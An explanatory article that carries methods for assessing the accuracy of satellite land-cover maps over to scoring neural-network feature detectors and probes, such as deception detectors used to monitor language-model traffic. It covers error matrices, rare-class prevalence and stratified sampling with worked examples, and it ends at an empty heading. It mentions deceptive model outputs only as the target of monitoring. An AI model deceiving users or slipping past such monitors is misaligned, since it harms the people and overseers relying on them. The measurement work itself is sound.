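# Lessons from satellite land-cover mapping for scoring feature detectors in neural networks

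## Land-cover maps, feature detectors and the two ways each can be wrong

A land-cover map divides a territory into small squares and gives each square one class, such as forest, cropland, water or built-up land. Computer programs now make most of these maps by classifying satellite images, and all the maps contain errors. Since the 1980s, remote-sensing researchers have worked out how to measure those errors and report them so that people who didn't make the map can rely on the figures.

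Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside neural networks, faces a similar but newer problem. Researchers look for numbers inside a network that rise when the input contains some concept, such as a lie or a request for help with a weapon. Anyone who wants to use such a number as an alarm has to say how often the alarm is right. In both fields, the class that matters most may be rare, such as cleared land in a mostly intact forest or deception in a stream of mostly ordinary messages. But the two fields developed separately, so applying a mapping method to networks has to be justified by argument, and each step needs checking. The argument starts from the observation that a map and a detector can make the same two kinds of mistake.

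### How a map gives every pixel a class

A land-cover map is divided into square pixels, typically 10 to 30 metres on a side. A satellite records the light reflected from each pixel in several bands, often on many dates, and a classifier (a program that has learned from labelled examples) uses these measurements to assign the pixel a class. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO products* (Sialelli, Young and colleagues, 2026), a guide to map-making, describes the simple case of WorldCereal, a global map of cropland and crop types in which every pixel is classified independently of its neighbours.

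The colour of each pixel in a finished map often comes from a graded number. The neural network behind *Dynamic World* (2022), by Brown, Brumby, Guzder-Williams and colleagues, gives each pixel a probability for each of nine classes, and the map shows the most probable one. The data page for Land & Carbon Lab's *Dynamic World* (2024) advises users who want only confidently classified pixels to set a threshold and drop every pixel whose top probability falls below it.

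### How a feature becomes a detector

A neural network turns its input into an output through layers of arithmetic. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activity. A feature is a single number computed from this activity that researchers take to respond to one concept. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, call any such number a "unit", and their framework covers neurons, sparse autoencoder features and probes.

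A neuron is the simplest case, since its output is one entry in the list. A neuron in an image classifier might take high values on photographs of dogs and cats and near zero on everything else.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which is why researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes the first network's activity, a list of numbers, and converts it into a much longer list in which only a few entries are nonzero. It then rebuilds the original list from those few. Each entry of the longer list is a feature. One feature might be active on passages about bridges and zero elsewhere. Nobody chooses the features in advance, so a person or a language model labels each one afterwards by looking at what it responds to, and the label may be wrong.

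To build a probe, a researcher chooses the concept first. For deception, they might collect 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive statements, run them through the network, record its activity and fit a small classifier that separates the two groups. The classifier's output is then a score for deception.

A feature detector combines a feature or probe, which outputs a number, with a threshold above which it flags the concept as present. Researchers choose this threshold in different ways. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, counts a feature as firing whenever its value exceeds zero. Oikarinen and colleagues count a fixed fraction of inputs as active, such as the 5% with the highest values, and tune that fraction on a small held-out set of neurons. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) locates the reliable part of a concept's signal in the highest activations, which favors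 a high threshold.

Raising the threshold can only remove inputs from the flagged set, so false alarms fall or stay the same, and misses rise or stay the same. The same feature therefore yields many detectors with different error rates, and an accuracy figure without its threshold cannot be matched to any one of them.

### The error matrix

Measuring errors requires a second, better judgement of the same pixel or input, called the reference label. For a map, this label comes from a field visit or from a trained person who studies the imagery closely. Trained interpreters labelled 8,360 pixels for each year from 1984 to 2023 to check the United States' national map, according to USGS's *Annual National Land Cover Database (NLCD) Collection 1.0 Validation Tables* (2025). For a feature detector, a person or a language model reads the input and decides whether the concept is there.

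The error matrix, also known as the confusion matrix, crosses the two judgements. Take an invented region of 10,000 pixels, 200 of which lost their forest last year, and an invented map of that loss:

| | Reference: loss | Reference: no loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Map: loss** | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| **Map: no loss** | 50 | 9,650 | 9,700 |
| **Total** | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The same arithmetic applies to feature detectors. If we replace pixels with messages and forest loss with deception, the table describes a detector that flags 300 of 10,000 messages.

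The 10,000 units are the population, the full set that an accuracy claim covers. Prevalence is the share of the population that truly belongs to the class, here 200 in 10,000, or 2%. It comes from the bottom row of the table, not from the share that the map shows as loss, which is 3%. Every pixel in this example has a reference label. Real projects can rarely afford that, so mappers label a random sample and weight the results to represent the population.

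The map can be wrong in two ways. It shows loss on 150 pixels where the forest still stands; these are commission errors, or false alarms. It also leaves out 50 pixels of real loss; these are omission errors, or misses. Each kind of error has its own measure of accuracy:

- User's accuracy is the share of the mapped class that truly belongs to it: 150 / 300 = 50%. The commission rate is the remainder, also 50%.
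- Producer's accuracy is the share of the true class that the map captures: 150 / 200 = 75%. The omission rate is the remaining 25%.

In machine learning, the same two ratios are called precision and recall, as Sialelli and colleagues state explicitly. This part of the analogy between maps and detectors holds by definition.

The commission rate is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, which machine-learning papers often report. Both count the same 150 false alarms, but the false positive rate divides them by the 9,800 pixels without loss. A developer could therefore truthfully report a false positive rate of 1.5% for a detector even though half of the pixels it flags are false alarms.

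### Whose question each accuracy answers

*Accuracy Assessment* (Story and Congalton, 1986) named the two measures user's accuracy and producer's accuracy. The user has the map and wants to know what is on the ground, so user's accuracy is the probability that a pixel mapped as hardwood turns out to be hardwood when someone goes there. A guide from the American Museum of Natural History, which uses this example, calls the measure "consumer's accuracy". The producer made the map and starts from the ground, so producer's accuracy is the probability that a stand of hardwood someone has visited is mapped as hardwood.

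Similar terms in older papers can mean something different. In *Classification Accuracy*, Aronoff (1982) used "producer's risk" to mean the chance of rejecting an acceptable map and "consumer's risk" to mean the chance of accepting an inaccurate one. Both risks concern decisions about a whole map, and neither equals one minus the similarly named accuracy.

The two accuracies can differ widely for a single class. Congalton (2009), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Remotely Sensed Data*, gives a teaching example with 100 reference sites in forest, water and urban land. Thirty of the sites are forest and the map labels 28 of them correctly, so the producer's accuracy for forest is 93%. But the map labels 57 sites as forest, including 14 that are water and 15 that are urban, so the user's accuracy is only 49%. The producer's accuracy is high partly because the map labels almost twice as many sites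 as forest as there really are. The opposite happens with urban land, where the map labels only 20 of the 40 urban sites correctly, but 20 of the 22 sites it labels as urban really are.

For a detector, the user is whoever receives the alarms and must decide whether to act on one. Whoever is accountable for the cases the detector missed asks the producer's question. In a small company, the same person may well do both and need both numbers.

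### Why overall accuracy misleads when the class is rare

Overall accuracy is the share of all units on which the map and the reference label agree. *Accuracy and Area Estimation* (Olofsson, 2025) reports that accuracy assessments concentrated on this figure for most of the 1980s, and uses an example to show why it fails for small classes. In a region with 98% stable forest and 2% forest loss, a map that shows forest on every pixel has an overall accuracy of 98% but is useless because it shows no loss. Its producer's accuracy for loss is zero, and its user's accuracy for loss is undefined because no pixels are mapped as loss.

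The invented map above has the same 2% prevalence. It agrees with the reference on 150 + 9,650 of 10,000 pixels, so its overall accuracy is also exactly 98%, even though it finds three quarters of the cleared land and the other map finds none. Stehman (2020), in *Ground Verification and Accuracy Assessment*, strongly recommends user's and producer's accuracy because overall accuracy gives no information about any particular class.

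A detector that never fires also scores high on plain accuracy, and its score rises as the concept becomes rarer. If one message in 10,000 is deceptive, such a detector is 99.99% accurate. When Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics, plain accuracy was among those that failed, mainly because of rare concepts.

Prevalence also acts on precision. Write *r* for recall, *f* for the false positive rate and *π* for prevalence. A share *rπ* of the population consists of correct alarms and a share *f*(1 − *π*) of false ones, so

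precision = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

With the example's *r* = 75% and *f* = 1.5%, precision is 50% at a prevalence of 2%. The same detector would have a precision of 98% on a test set in which half of the inputs contain the concept, and about 5% at a prevalence of one in a thousand. These figures assume that *r* and *f* stay fixed as the population changes, which is optimistic if the new population contains harder cases.

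### Rare concepts for which both errors are costly

Many safety-relevant concepts probably lie at the low end of that range. People mostly ask language models for ordinary work such as code, summaries, translations and homework, and only a tiny share of requests are for help with a nerve agent. Deception is also likely to be uncommon in released models, because a model that deceived its users in a large share of its answers would be hard to overlook, and its developers would have strong reasons to retrain it before release. The concepts are also narrow. For example, a model that summarises a novel with a liar in it is not deceiving anyone, even though the novel mentions deception. These arguments do not give a prevalence figure for any particular service.

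A feature's firing rate does not give the prevalence either. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports that firing rates differ by many orders of magnitude between features. When one small language model was run on 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words), none of the standard features in the comparison fired on more than a tenth of the data. But a firing rate corresponds to the 3% of pixels on which the map shows loss, whereas prevalence corresponds to the 2% that actually lost their forest. The gap between them depends on the errors the assessment is supposed to measure.

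Misses matter because a single one may allow the harm the detector was meant to prevent. Someone who needs only one usable answer about a weapon can fail three times and succeed on the fourth. False alarms matter because there can be so many of them. Suppose a service handles ten million messages a day, one in a thousand of them deceptive, and runs the detector from the example. It catches 7,500 of the 10,000 deceptive messages but also flags about 153,000 innocent ones. If people review the alarms, they will find roughly twenty false ones for every real one and may soon stop reading closely. If the service blocks flagged messages automatically, it will block messages from honest users. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but increase misses, and nobody can judge that tradeoff from one of the two accuracies alone.

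### When "recall" means precision

Interpretability papers also report precision and recall, but some of them swap the two terms because they make a different choice about what counts as the truth. Many researchers start from a written explanation of a feature, such as "pets", and test whether someone can use that explanation to predict when the feature fires. They treat the feature's behaviour as the truth and the explanation as the basis for the prediction. Oikarinen and colleagues call this framing simulation. In the opposite framing, classification, researchers use the feature to predict whether the concept is present.

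In their own example, precision and recall swap values between simulation and classification. Six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a "pets" neuron fires only on the first three. The explanation being scored is "dog". Simulation uses the explanation to predict when the neuron fires. "Dog" correctly predicts two of the three firings, so recall is 2/3, and it makes no false predictions of firing, so precision is 1. Classification uses the neuron's firings to detect dogs. Two of the three firings are on dogs, so precision is 2/3, and the neuron fires on both dogs, so recall is 1.

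| Concept | Share of firings that show the concept (simulation: recall; detector: precision) | Share of the concept's images that fire the neuron (simulation: precision; detector: recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2/3 | 2/2 |
| Cat | 1/3 | 1/1 |
| Pet | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Animal | 3/3 | 3/6 |

The row for "animal" could mislead a reader. Under simulation, the explanation "animal" has a perfect recall of 1. A reader who thinks of the neuron as an animal detector would conclude that it finds every animal, but it misses the bear, the monkey and the flamingo. The same confusion can arise with a very common test, in which people look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and check whether the concept is present. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this test measures only recall in the simulation sense. For a detector, that is precision, so the test gives no information about how often the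 detector misses the concept.

Oikarinen and colleagues call the choice of framing arbitrary and note that published papers choose differently, so their definitions of precision conflict. *SynthSAEBench* scores each feature as a classifier for its concept. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, the scorer instead judges whether a stretch of text makes the feature fire. The F1 score, a common average of precision and recall, weights the two kinds of error equally, so it is the same in both framings but cannot show which kind of error a detector makes.

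From here on, the feature is the detector and the reference label is the truth, whatever words a source uses. Precision, like user's accuracy, is the share of flagged inputs that contain the concept. Recall, like producer's accuracy, is the share of inputs containing the concept that the detector flags.

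## How a random sample gives the accuracy of a whole map

Mappers use a few hundred or a few thousand labelled pixels to estimate the error matrix of a map with millions or billions of pixels. The estimate's reliability depends largely on how they choose the labelled pixels.

### Why the draw has to be random

Most map assessments rely on design-based inference, in which the random choice of pixels justifies the estimate. Stehman and Foody's *Key Issues in Rigorous Accuracy Assessment of Land Cover Products* describes the labels of every pixel, examined or not, as fixed, and only the choice of pixels as random. The method therefore needs no model of where or why the map is wrong, but it does assume that the reference labels are correct, or very nearly so.

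A pixel's inclusion probability, *q*, is the chance that the draw picks it. Suppose the mapper counts each picked pixel 1/*q* times. A pixel with one chance in 100 then counts as 100 pixels if it is picked and as none if it isn't. Averaged over all possible samples, it counts as *q* × 1/*q* = 1 pixel. The same is true of every other pixel, so the weighted count of pixels of missed forest loss, for example, is on average the true number. Statisticians call such an estimator unbiased. Any single sample can still be some way off, and the standard error measures how far off it is likely to be.

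The reasoning holds only for a probability sample, which Olofsson, Foody and colleagues (2014), in *Good practices for estimating area and assessing accuracy of land change*, define by two conditions:

- The mapper knows the inclusion probability of every unit in the sample. Otherwise nobody can compute 1/*q*.
- Every unit in the population has an inclusion probability above zero. A pixel that the draw can never pick counts on average as zero pixels instead of one.

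These conditions rule out some shortcuts. Visiting only sites near roads gives remote sites no chance of selection. Drawing pixels at random and then discarding those that lie close together changes the inclusion probabilities in a way that is hard to work out. Stehman and Foody see no need for such spacing. Neighbouring pixels tend to share errors, but this affects only the precision of the estimates and doesn't bias them. Likewise, near-identical messages from one user don't bias the estimate for a detector, provided that the draw was random.

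Neither condition requires equal probabilities. Stehman and Foody call it a myth that each class's share of the sample must match its share of the population. A mapper can sample a rare class ten times as densely as the rest of the map, as long as the weights correct for the difference.

### The three parts of an assessment

Mappers divide an accuracy assessment into three parts. The sampling design is the method for drawing the sample. The response design sets out how each sampled unit is judged, including the size of the unit, the evidence labellers look at, the instructions they follow and what counts as agreement between the map and the reference. The analysis turns the labelled sample into estimates, using formulas that have to match the sampling design.

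Anyone who assesses a feature detector has to settle the same three things. The response design needs particular care because a feature often produces one value per token, while a person judges the whole message. A researcher could flag a message when any token exceeds the threshold, or only when the average does. These rules define different detectors with different error rates, so the researcher has to choose one before counting errors.

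### From sample counts to shares of the map

Mappers often divide the map into strata and draw a separate random sample from each. The simplest strata are the map's own classes. Every pixel in a stratum then has the same inclusion probability, and the stratified estimator gives each cell of the error matrix:

cell's share of the area = stratum's share of the area × sample count in the cell ÷ sample size of the stratum.

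If the map shows deforestation on 2% of the land, and 66 of the 75 pixels sampled from that 2% are deforested, the cell for correctly mapped deforestation holds 2% × 66/75 = 1.76% of the area. This is the same 1/*q* weighting, expressed in shares of the area instead of pixel counts.

The formulas of Olofsson and colleagues for the two accuracies become fairly short when written for a single class. Let stratum 1 be the land mapped as that class. For each stratum *i*, let *Wᵢ* be its share of the map, *nᵢ* its sample size and *sᵢ* the share of its sampled pixels that truly belong to the class. The class then covers an estimated share *T* of the land, the sum of *Wᵢsᵢ* over all strata, and

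user's accuracy: *U* = *s*₁

producer's accuracy: *P* = *W*₁*s*₁ / *T*.

For the standard errors, write *vᵢ* = *sᵢ*(1 − *sᵢ*) / (*nᵢ* − 1). Then

SE(*U*) = √*v*₁

SE(*P*) = √[ (1 − *P*)² *W*₁² *v*₁ + *P*² Σ *Wᵢ*² *vᵢ* ] / *T*,

where the sum Σ runs over every stratum except the first. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate.

User's accuracy depends only on the sample from stratum 1, since commission errors can occur only where the map shows the class. Producer's accuracy depends on all the strata, because the missed pixels could be anywhere else on the map.

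Olofsson and colleagues recommend the same estimator when the mapper draws a simple random sample of the whole map and sorts its pixels into strata afterwards. A team scoring a feature detector could do the same with one labelled random sample of messages. The team can choose any threshold, sort the sample into flagged and unflagged messages, and weight the two groups by their shares of all traffic, which it can find without labels by running the feature on every message. The same labelled sample can therefore be used for every threshold, although it may contain very few examples of a rare concept.

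### Three missed pixels out of 69

To illustrate the method, Olofsson and colleagues invented a ten-million-pixel map of forest change between 2000 and 2010. They use its four classes as strata for a sample of 640 pixels, which deliberately includes 75 from each of the two change classes, though together these cover only 3.5% of the map. Three analysts inspect satellite images of each sampled pixel to decide its reference label. The last column below divides the number of pixels in each map class by the number sampled from that class.

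| Map class | Reference: deforestation | Reference: forest gain | Reference: stable forest | Reference: stable non-forest | Sample size | Pixels on the map | Pixels per sampled pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deforestation** | 66 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 75 | 200,000 | 2,667 |
| **Forest gain** | 0 | 55 | 8 | 12 | 75 | 150,000 | 2,000 |
| **Stable forest** | 1 | 0 | 153 | 11 | 165 | 3,200,000 | 19,394 |
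| **Stable non-forest** | 2 | 1 | 9 | 313 | 325 | 6,450,000 | 19,846 |
| **Total** | 69 | 56 | 175 | 340 | 640 | 10,000,000 | |

The sample contains 69 truly deforested pixels, and the map labels 66 of them correctly. Each of those 66 represents about 2,700 pixels on the whole map, while each of the three misses represents more than 19,000. Scaled up, the correctly labeled pixels total 176,000 and the misses about 59,000. The producer's accuracy is therefore 176,000 out of some 235,000, or 75%, rather than the 96% given by the raw counts.

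The stratified estimator gives the whole matrix as percentages of the map's area:

| Map class | Reference: deforestation | Reference: forest gain | Reference: stable forest | Reference: stable non-forest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deforestation** | 1.76 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| **Forest gain** | 0 | 1.10 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 1.5 |
| **Stable forest** | 0.19 | 0 | 29.67 | 2.13 | 32.0 |
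| **Stable non-forest** | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.79 | 62.12 | 64.5 |
| **Total** | 2.35 | 1.30 | 31.75 | 64.60 | 100 |

User's accuracy for deforestation is 66/75 = 88%, with a confidence interval of ±7 points. Producer's accuracy is 75% ± 21 points, an interval three times as wide. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the three misses in the two stable strata, which account for over 99% of the variance in the formula. The analysts found one deforested pixel in the stable forest stratum. If they had found none, the estimate would have been 82%, and if they had found two, it would have been 69%. Producer's accuracy for forest gain depends even more on a single pixel. The raw counts give 55 of 56, or 98%, but the one miss lowers the weighted estimate to 85% ± 23 points.

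The bottom row of the second table also estimates prevalence. The map shows 200,000 deforested pixels, but the estimated true number is about 235,000, give or take 68,000. The same calculation would estimate the prevalence of deception in a stream of messages, which a feature's firing rate cannot do.

Accuracy computed from raw counts can be too low or too high. In an example from Stehman and Foody, 25 pixels are sampled from each of four map classes, the largest covering 60% of the map and the smallest 5%. Weighting raises the producer's accuracy of the largest class from 70% to 91% and lowers that of the smallest from 73% to 43%. Raw counts usually overstate the producer's accuracy of a rare class because its hits come from a densely sampled stratum and its misses from thinly sampled ones. Olofsson notes that this is often a problem in studies of tropical deforestation, where intact forest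 forms one huge stratum and a single omission found there carries a large weight.

Feature detectors for rare concepts would have the same problem, but worse. The service described earlier handles ten million messages a day, and its detector flags about 160,000 of them, catching 7,500 deceptive messages and missing 2,500. Suppose a team draws 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged messages at random and labels them all perfectly. They would expect to find about 47 deceptive messages in the flagged group. In the unflagged group, where only one message in about 3,900 is deceptive, they have a 78% chance of finding none. They would then estimate recall at 100%, with a standard error of zero because the sample contains no misses. If they do find one, it stands for 9,840 messages, and the estimated recall drops to around 43%. The true recall is 75%, and this sample is very unlikely to give an estimate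 near it. The draw is random and the weights are right, but the sample contains too few unflagged messages to estimate how many deceptive ones the detector misses.

### Testing a model and validating a map

Machine-learning researchers usually measure a model's accuracy on a test set of labelled examples set aside before training. Sialelli and colleagues call this model evaluation and distinguish it from map validation, which estimates how accurate the finished map is over all the land it covers. The two accuracy figures can differ widely, because a test set is typically not a probability sample of the map and may lack whole types of landscape.

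Sialelli and colleagues compare two global maps. One is WorldCereal's cropland layer, for which the team drew 50,000 sites at random before the maps existed, so nobody could favour places where the map was accurate. They used an equal-area projection, which gives a hectare in Norway the same chance of being chosen as a hectare in Kenya. Several experts then interpreted each site from high-resolution images and satellite time series. The resulting user's and producer's accuracies are estimates for the whole map.

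In *ECHOSAT*, Pauls, Schrödter and colleagues (2026) describe how they made and tested the second map, which shows tree height. Their reference heights come from GEDI, a laser instrument on the International Space Station that measures vegetation height in scattered circles about 25 metres wide. They divided the land into roughly 13,000 image tiles, took up to 230 patches from each and held out one patch per tile for testing. This spreads the test across continents and types of vegetation, but it is still model evaluation. GEDI takes no measurements north of 51.6° N, so most of the northern forests of Canada, Scandinavia and Siberia had no chance of being included in the test. The training and test labels also come from the same instrument, so any systematic error in its heights would affect both and could go unnoticed.

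Sialelli and colleagues see a similar problem even when the training data are a probability sample. They advise against setting part of such a sample aside for validation, because errors in the training labels may carry over to the reference labels and make the map look more accurate than it is.

The two maps had different tests because people can recognise cropland in an image but can't measure tree height from one. Safety-relevant concepts may differ in the same way. A reader can usually tell from a message that it asks for help with a nerve agent. But whether a model's answer is deceptive may depend on information inside the model that the text doesn't show. In that case, labellers wouldn't have enough evidence even if the sample were perfectly random.

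### Which of the two a feature score resembles

Most feature scores are closer to model evaluation than to map validation, and the common test on a feature's strongest activations falls short of both. This test always selects the inputs with the highest activations and gives all others an inclusion probability of zero, like a mapper who checks only the pixels with the highest deforestation scores. The result is valid for those pixels, but not for the rest of the mapped deforestation, where scores are lower and errors are probably more common, or for any land not mapped as deforested.

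Other researchers use a labelled collection of inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues cite the example of Bau and colleagues, who in 2017 assembled a labelled image dataset and measured how much a neuron's activations overlapped with the labels. Such a collection includes inputs that don't activate the neuron, so it can reveal missed instances of a concept. But the researchers chose the inputs, and a rare concept may be far more common among them than in the inputs a deployed system receives. Mappers would call this kind of scoring model evaluation.

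*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) comes closest to map validation. Its method estimates how well an explanation matches a neuron across all inputs, including those on which the neuron responds weakly or not at all. It uses importance sampling, which draws more informative inputs with a higher probability and then corrects for this with weights, on the same principle as counting a pixel 1/*q* times. Importance sampling cut the cost of rating by a factor of about 30 compared with uniform sampling. A researcher who wanted to state the accuracy of a deployed detector would still have to sample from the deployed system's inputs and report precision and recall at a stated threshold.

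### When a probability sample is out of reach

Mappers often cannot get the sample they want. Some sites are too dangerous or expensive to visit, and persistent cloud can hide others in the images labellers need. Researchers who study feature detectors from outside an AI company rarely have access to the messages its models receive, and nobody can sample next month's messages yet. As a result, few studies can meet the standard of random sampling.

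When gaps are small, mappers keep the random design and record any problems. Olofsson and colleagues accept that some sampled sites will end up without a label, but they find it hard to imagine a rigorous assessment with unknown inclusion probabilities. Stehman and Foody advise drawing the sample from the whole region even if very sharp images cover only part of it. The labellers then use the best evidence available for each site, and the report states which sites had the sharp images.

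A mapper who has no random sample can use model-based inference. The mapper treats each pixel's correctness as a random outcome and fits a statistical model that predicts it from other information, such as the type of landscape. The mapper can fit the model to any existing reference sites, including ones chosen for convenience, and then use its predictions to estimate accuracy elsewhere. A researcher could do the same for a detector by predicting its errors from a message's topic, language and length. But the accuracy estimate depends on how well the model predicts errors. If deceptive messages in real use are unlike any in the test data, the test data provide no basis for predicting errors on them, yet the model may still produce a figure that looks precise. Stehman and Foody add that each accuracy estimate needs its own model, whose assumptions someone has to check. Sialelli and colleagues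 report that few operational map assessments use the approach.

The other option is to make a smaller claim. The WorldCereal team couldn't identify crop types from satellite images, so they checked that part of the map against street-level photographs wherever they could find suitable ones. They reported the result as agreement instead of accuracy because it applies only to the places photographed. Researchers who score feature detectors could use the same wording without extra work. A test set chosen for convenience can support the claim "the detector agreed with the labels on 90% of this test set", but not "the detector is 90% accurate".

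Sometimes a mapper can also reuse a random sample that someone else drew. Sialelli and colleagues give the example of a national forest inventory, which can validate a national forest map if the inventory used a probability design and its definition of forest is compatible with the map's. If a mapper uses the inventory to check a global land-cover map that defines forest differently, the result is again only agreement.

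AI companies are in a better position than outside researchers, because a company that stores its users' messages can draw a random sample from last month's log with almost no work beyond the labelling. The estimate then covers that log, apart from any messages the company was not allowed to keep. Applying the estimate to next month's messages also requires assuming that the traffic, and the detector's errors on it, will stay much the same. Random sampling cannot justify that step, which relies on a model of the errors, even if nobody has written the model down.

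## Sample design when the class or concept is rare

A random draw keeps an accuracy estimate unbiased, but its precision depends on how many labels the mapper collects in each stratum. When the class is rare, the best allocation of labels for estimating user's accuracy is a poor one for producer's accuracy, and sometimes no feasible allocation measures producer's accuracy well. Mappers have therefore looked for extra strata that are likely to contain the areas of the class that the map missed, and statisticians have found ways to get more precise estimates from the same number of labels.

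### Dividing the labels between strata

Splitting the labels equally among strata gives a more precise estimate of user's accuracy for mapped deforestation, because that small stratum gets as many labels as any other. A proportional split, which follows each stratum's share of the map, would give that stratum only a few.

Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, makes the standard error of an estimated area as small as possible for a given number of labels. With *Wᵢ* again for a stratum's share of the map and *sᵢ* for the share of its pixels that truly belong to the class, the number of labels in stratum *i* is proportional to

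*Wᵢ* √[*sᵢ*(1 − *sᵢ*)].

A stratum gets many labels if it is large or if it mixes pixels of the class with others. The same formula works for overall accuracy if *sᵢ* is the share of correctly mapped pixels. *Impact of sample size allocation when using stratified random sampling* (Stehman, 2012) concludes that equal allocation works well for user's accuracy, while Neyman allocation is better for area and overall accuracy. The conclusion extends to any two-way classification with one rare class, including that of a detector that either flags an input or doesn't.

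Olofsson and colleagues quantified the conflict when planning the sample for their hypothetical map of forest change. They guessed the map's error matrix in advance and calculated the standard errors that five ways of dividing 641 labels would give. The producer's accuracy column in the table comes from applying the formula in the previous section to that matrix, in which the map correctly labels 70% of the deforestation.

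| Allocation | Labels in mapped deforestation | Standard error, user's accuracy | Standard error, producer's accuracy | Standard error, deforested area (hectares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 160 | 0.036 | 0.16 | 4,035 |
| 100 per change class | 100 | 0.046 | 0.13 | 3,307 |
| 75 per change class | 75 | 0.053 | 0.12 | 3,138 |
| 50 per change class | 50 | 0.065 | 0.12 | 3,125 |
| Proportional | 13 | 0.132 | 0.11 | 3,600 |

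Switching from equal to proportional allocation nearly quadruples the standard error of user's accuracy, to 0.132. The 95% confidence interval then extends 26 points either way, which is too wide for most purposes. The same switch improves the precision of the producer's accuracy estimate only modestly, narrowing its interval from about ±31 points to ±22.

Olofsson and colleagues chose 75 labels for each of the two change classes. They generally advise giving each rare class 50 to 100 labels, dividing the rest among the common classes by area, and adjusting the allocation until the expected standard errors are acceptable. Neyman allocation for the deforested area, applied to the guessed matrix, would put 69 labels in mapped deforestation, so their compromise of 75 is close to optimal for estimating that area. A bad guess at the matrix widens the intervals but doesn't bias the estimates.

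Olofsson and colleagues point out that the labels from a sample stratified by one map can also be used to assess other maps, provided that each unit keeps its weight from the original draw. Similarly, a team with several features for the same concept could stratify by one feature and score all of them on the same labels, although the estimates for the other features would probably be less precise.

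### An extra stratum around mapped change

Suppose a map shows intact forest on 90% of a country, and 500 of the labeled sample points fall there. Each of those points that turns out to be a clearing the map missed adds 90%/500 = 0.18% of the country's land to the deforestation estimate. If the country lost 0.5% of its forest in the period, finding two such clearings instead of one raises the estimate by more than a third of the true total.

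Olofsson, Arévalo and colleagues (2020) explain in *Mitigating the effects of omission errors on area and area change estimates* that this has financial consequences. Some countries seek payments for reducing deforestation, and a few omissions can widen the confidence interval so much that a country has no statistically valid evidence of a reduction. Olofsson and colleagues propose splitting the large stable strata to address this.

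A mapper can define strata in any way that puts each pixel in exactly one stratum, and so can use what is known about where omissions are likely. According to Olofsson, missed change usually lies near mapped change, and stable forest far from mapped change is unlikely to contain much of it. Mappers therefore make a separate stratum from a buffer, a band of fixed width around the mapped change. Omissions found in the buffer carry small weights because the buffer is small. The rest of the forest still needs a sample, because otherwise its pixels would have no chance of selection.

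### Four distant misses in a map of South America

Jiang, Raichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Tree crop mapping of South America reveals links to deforestation and conservation*, used such a buffer. Their map shows where coffee, cocoa, oil palm and other tree crops grew in 2020, on a continent where these crops cover less than 1% of the land. The buffer was 300 metres wide in Brazil and up to 2,000 metres wide in countries with fewer samples. The team labelled 3,861 sites from high-resolution images:

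| Stratum | Area (million hectares) | Sites labelled | Sites with tree crops | Hectares per labelled site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapped tree crops | 8.7 | 1,549 | 1,277 | 5,640 |
| Buffer | 28.1 | 580 | 46 | 48,467 |
| All other land | 1,816.1 | 1,732 | 4 | 1,048,537 |

Jiang and colleagues give a user's accuracy of 82% and a producer's accuracy of 95% for this matrix. The 82% is sound because it involves only one stratum. The 95% is far too high, and is close to the unweighted figure of 1,277 out of 1,327. Elsewhere in the paper, they report area-adjusted figures of 83% and 66% for the four countries where tree crops cover more than 0.5% of the land.

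Weighting the whole table by area gives a producer's accuracy of 53%, with an interval of about ±16 points. This estimate is rough because it pools countries that the team sampled at different rates. The 46 misses in the buffer represent 2.2 million hectares of tree crops, while the four distant misses represent 4.2 million hectares and account for about 98% of the variance.

Omissions were much more common inside the buffer than outside it, but the buffer contained only about a third of the missed area. If the team had spread the same 2,312 labels at random over all the land not mapped as tree crops, the standard error of producer's accuracy would have been about 8.8 points instead of 8.2.

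*Improved area estimation technique based on the stratification of forest*, a conference abstract on deforestation reporting, also describes mixed results, calling spatial buffers "useful, but not always successful". The abstract proposes building the extra stratum from a continuous layer that gives each pixel's probability of change. Pixels with a middling probability then form the stratum, even if they are far from any mapped change.

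### One miss in a million transcripts

An invented example shows what the same arithmetic does to a feature detector. A company has 1,000,000 transcripts of conversations with its model and a feature that is supposed to detect deception. At the chosen threshold the feature flags 2,000 transcripts and stays silent on the other 998,000. People check a random sample from each group:

| | Transcripts | Checked | Contain deception | Transcripts per checked one |
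|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 2,000 | 200 | 160 | 10 |
| **Silent** | 998,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 499 |

Precision is 160/200 = 80%, plus or minus 6 points. The stratified estimate of recall is 1,600/2,099, or about 76%, because the 160 hits represent 1,600 transcripts and the single miss represents 499. The raw counts, which ignore these weights, would give a recall of 160/161, or 99%.

That estimate is very uncertain. The usual formula gives a margin of ±36 points, which puts the upper limit above 100%, so the formula is unreliable when the sample contains only one miss. A method for small counts, which treats the number of misses found as a Poisson variable, puts recall between 37% and 99%.

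For a concept this rare, the team can use a couple of hundred labels to estimate precision with almost no effect on the standard error of recall. The best split for estimating recall alone would put about 24 of the 2,200 labels in the flagged group instead of 200. Moving the other 176 to the silent group would reduce the standard error of recall only from 18.1 to 17.5 points, but would raise the standard error of precision from 2.8 to 8.3.

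The main constraint is the total number of labels. Planning a sample requires a guess at how common omissions are. A worked example in the documentation of AREA2, a tool for estimating accuracy and area, assumes that 1% of the land mapped as forest, non-forest or water is really forest loss. Applying the same 1% to the silent transcripts would imply almost 10,000 misses and a recall of 14%. With a more plausible guess of one miss per 2,000 silent transcripts, the team would need to check about 26,000 of them to reduce the standard error of recall to 5 percentage points.

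### When the sample contains no misses

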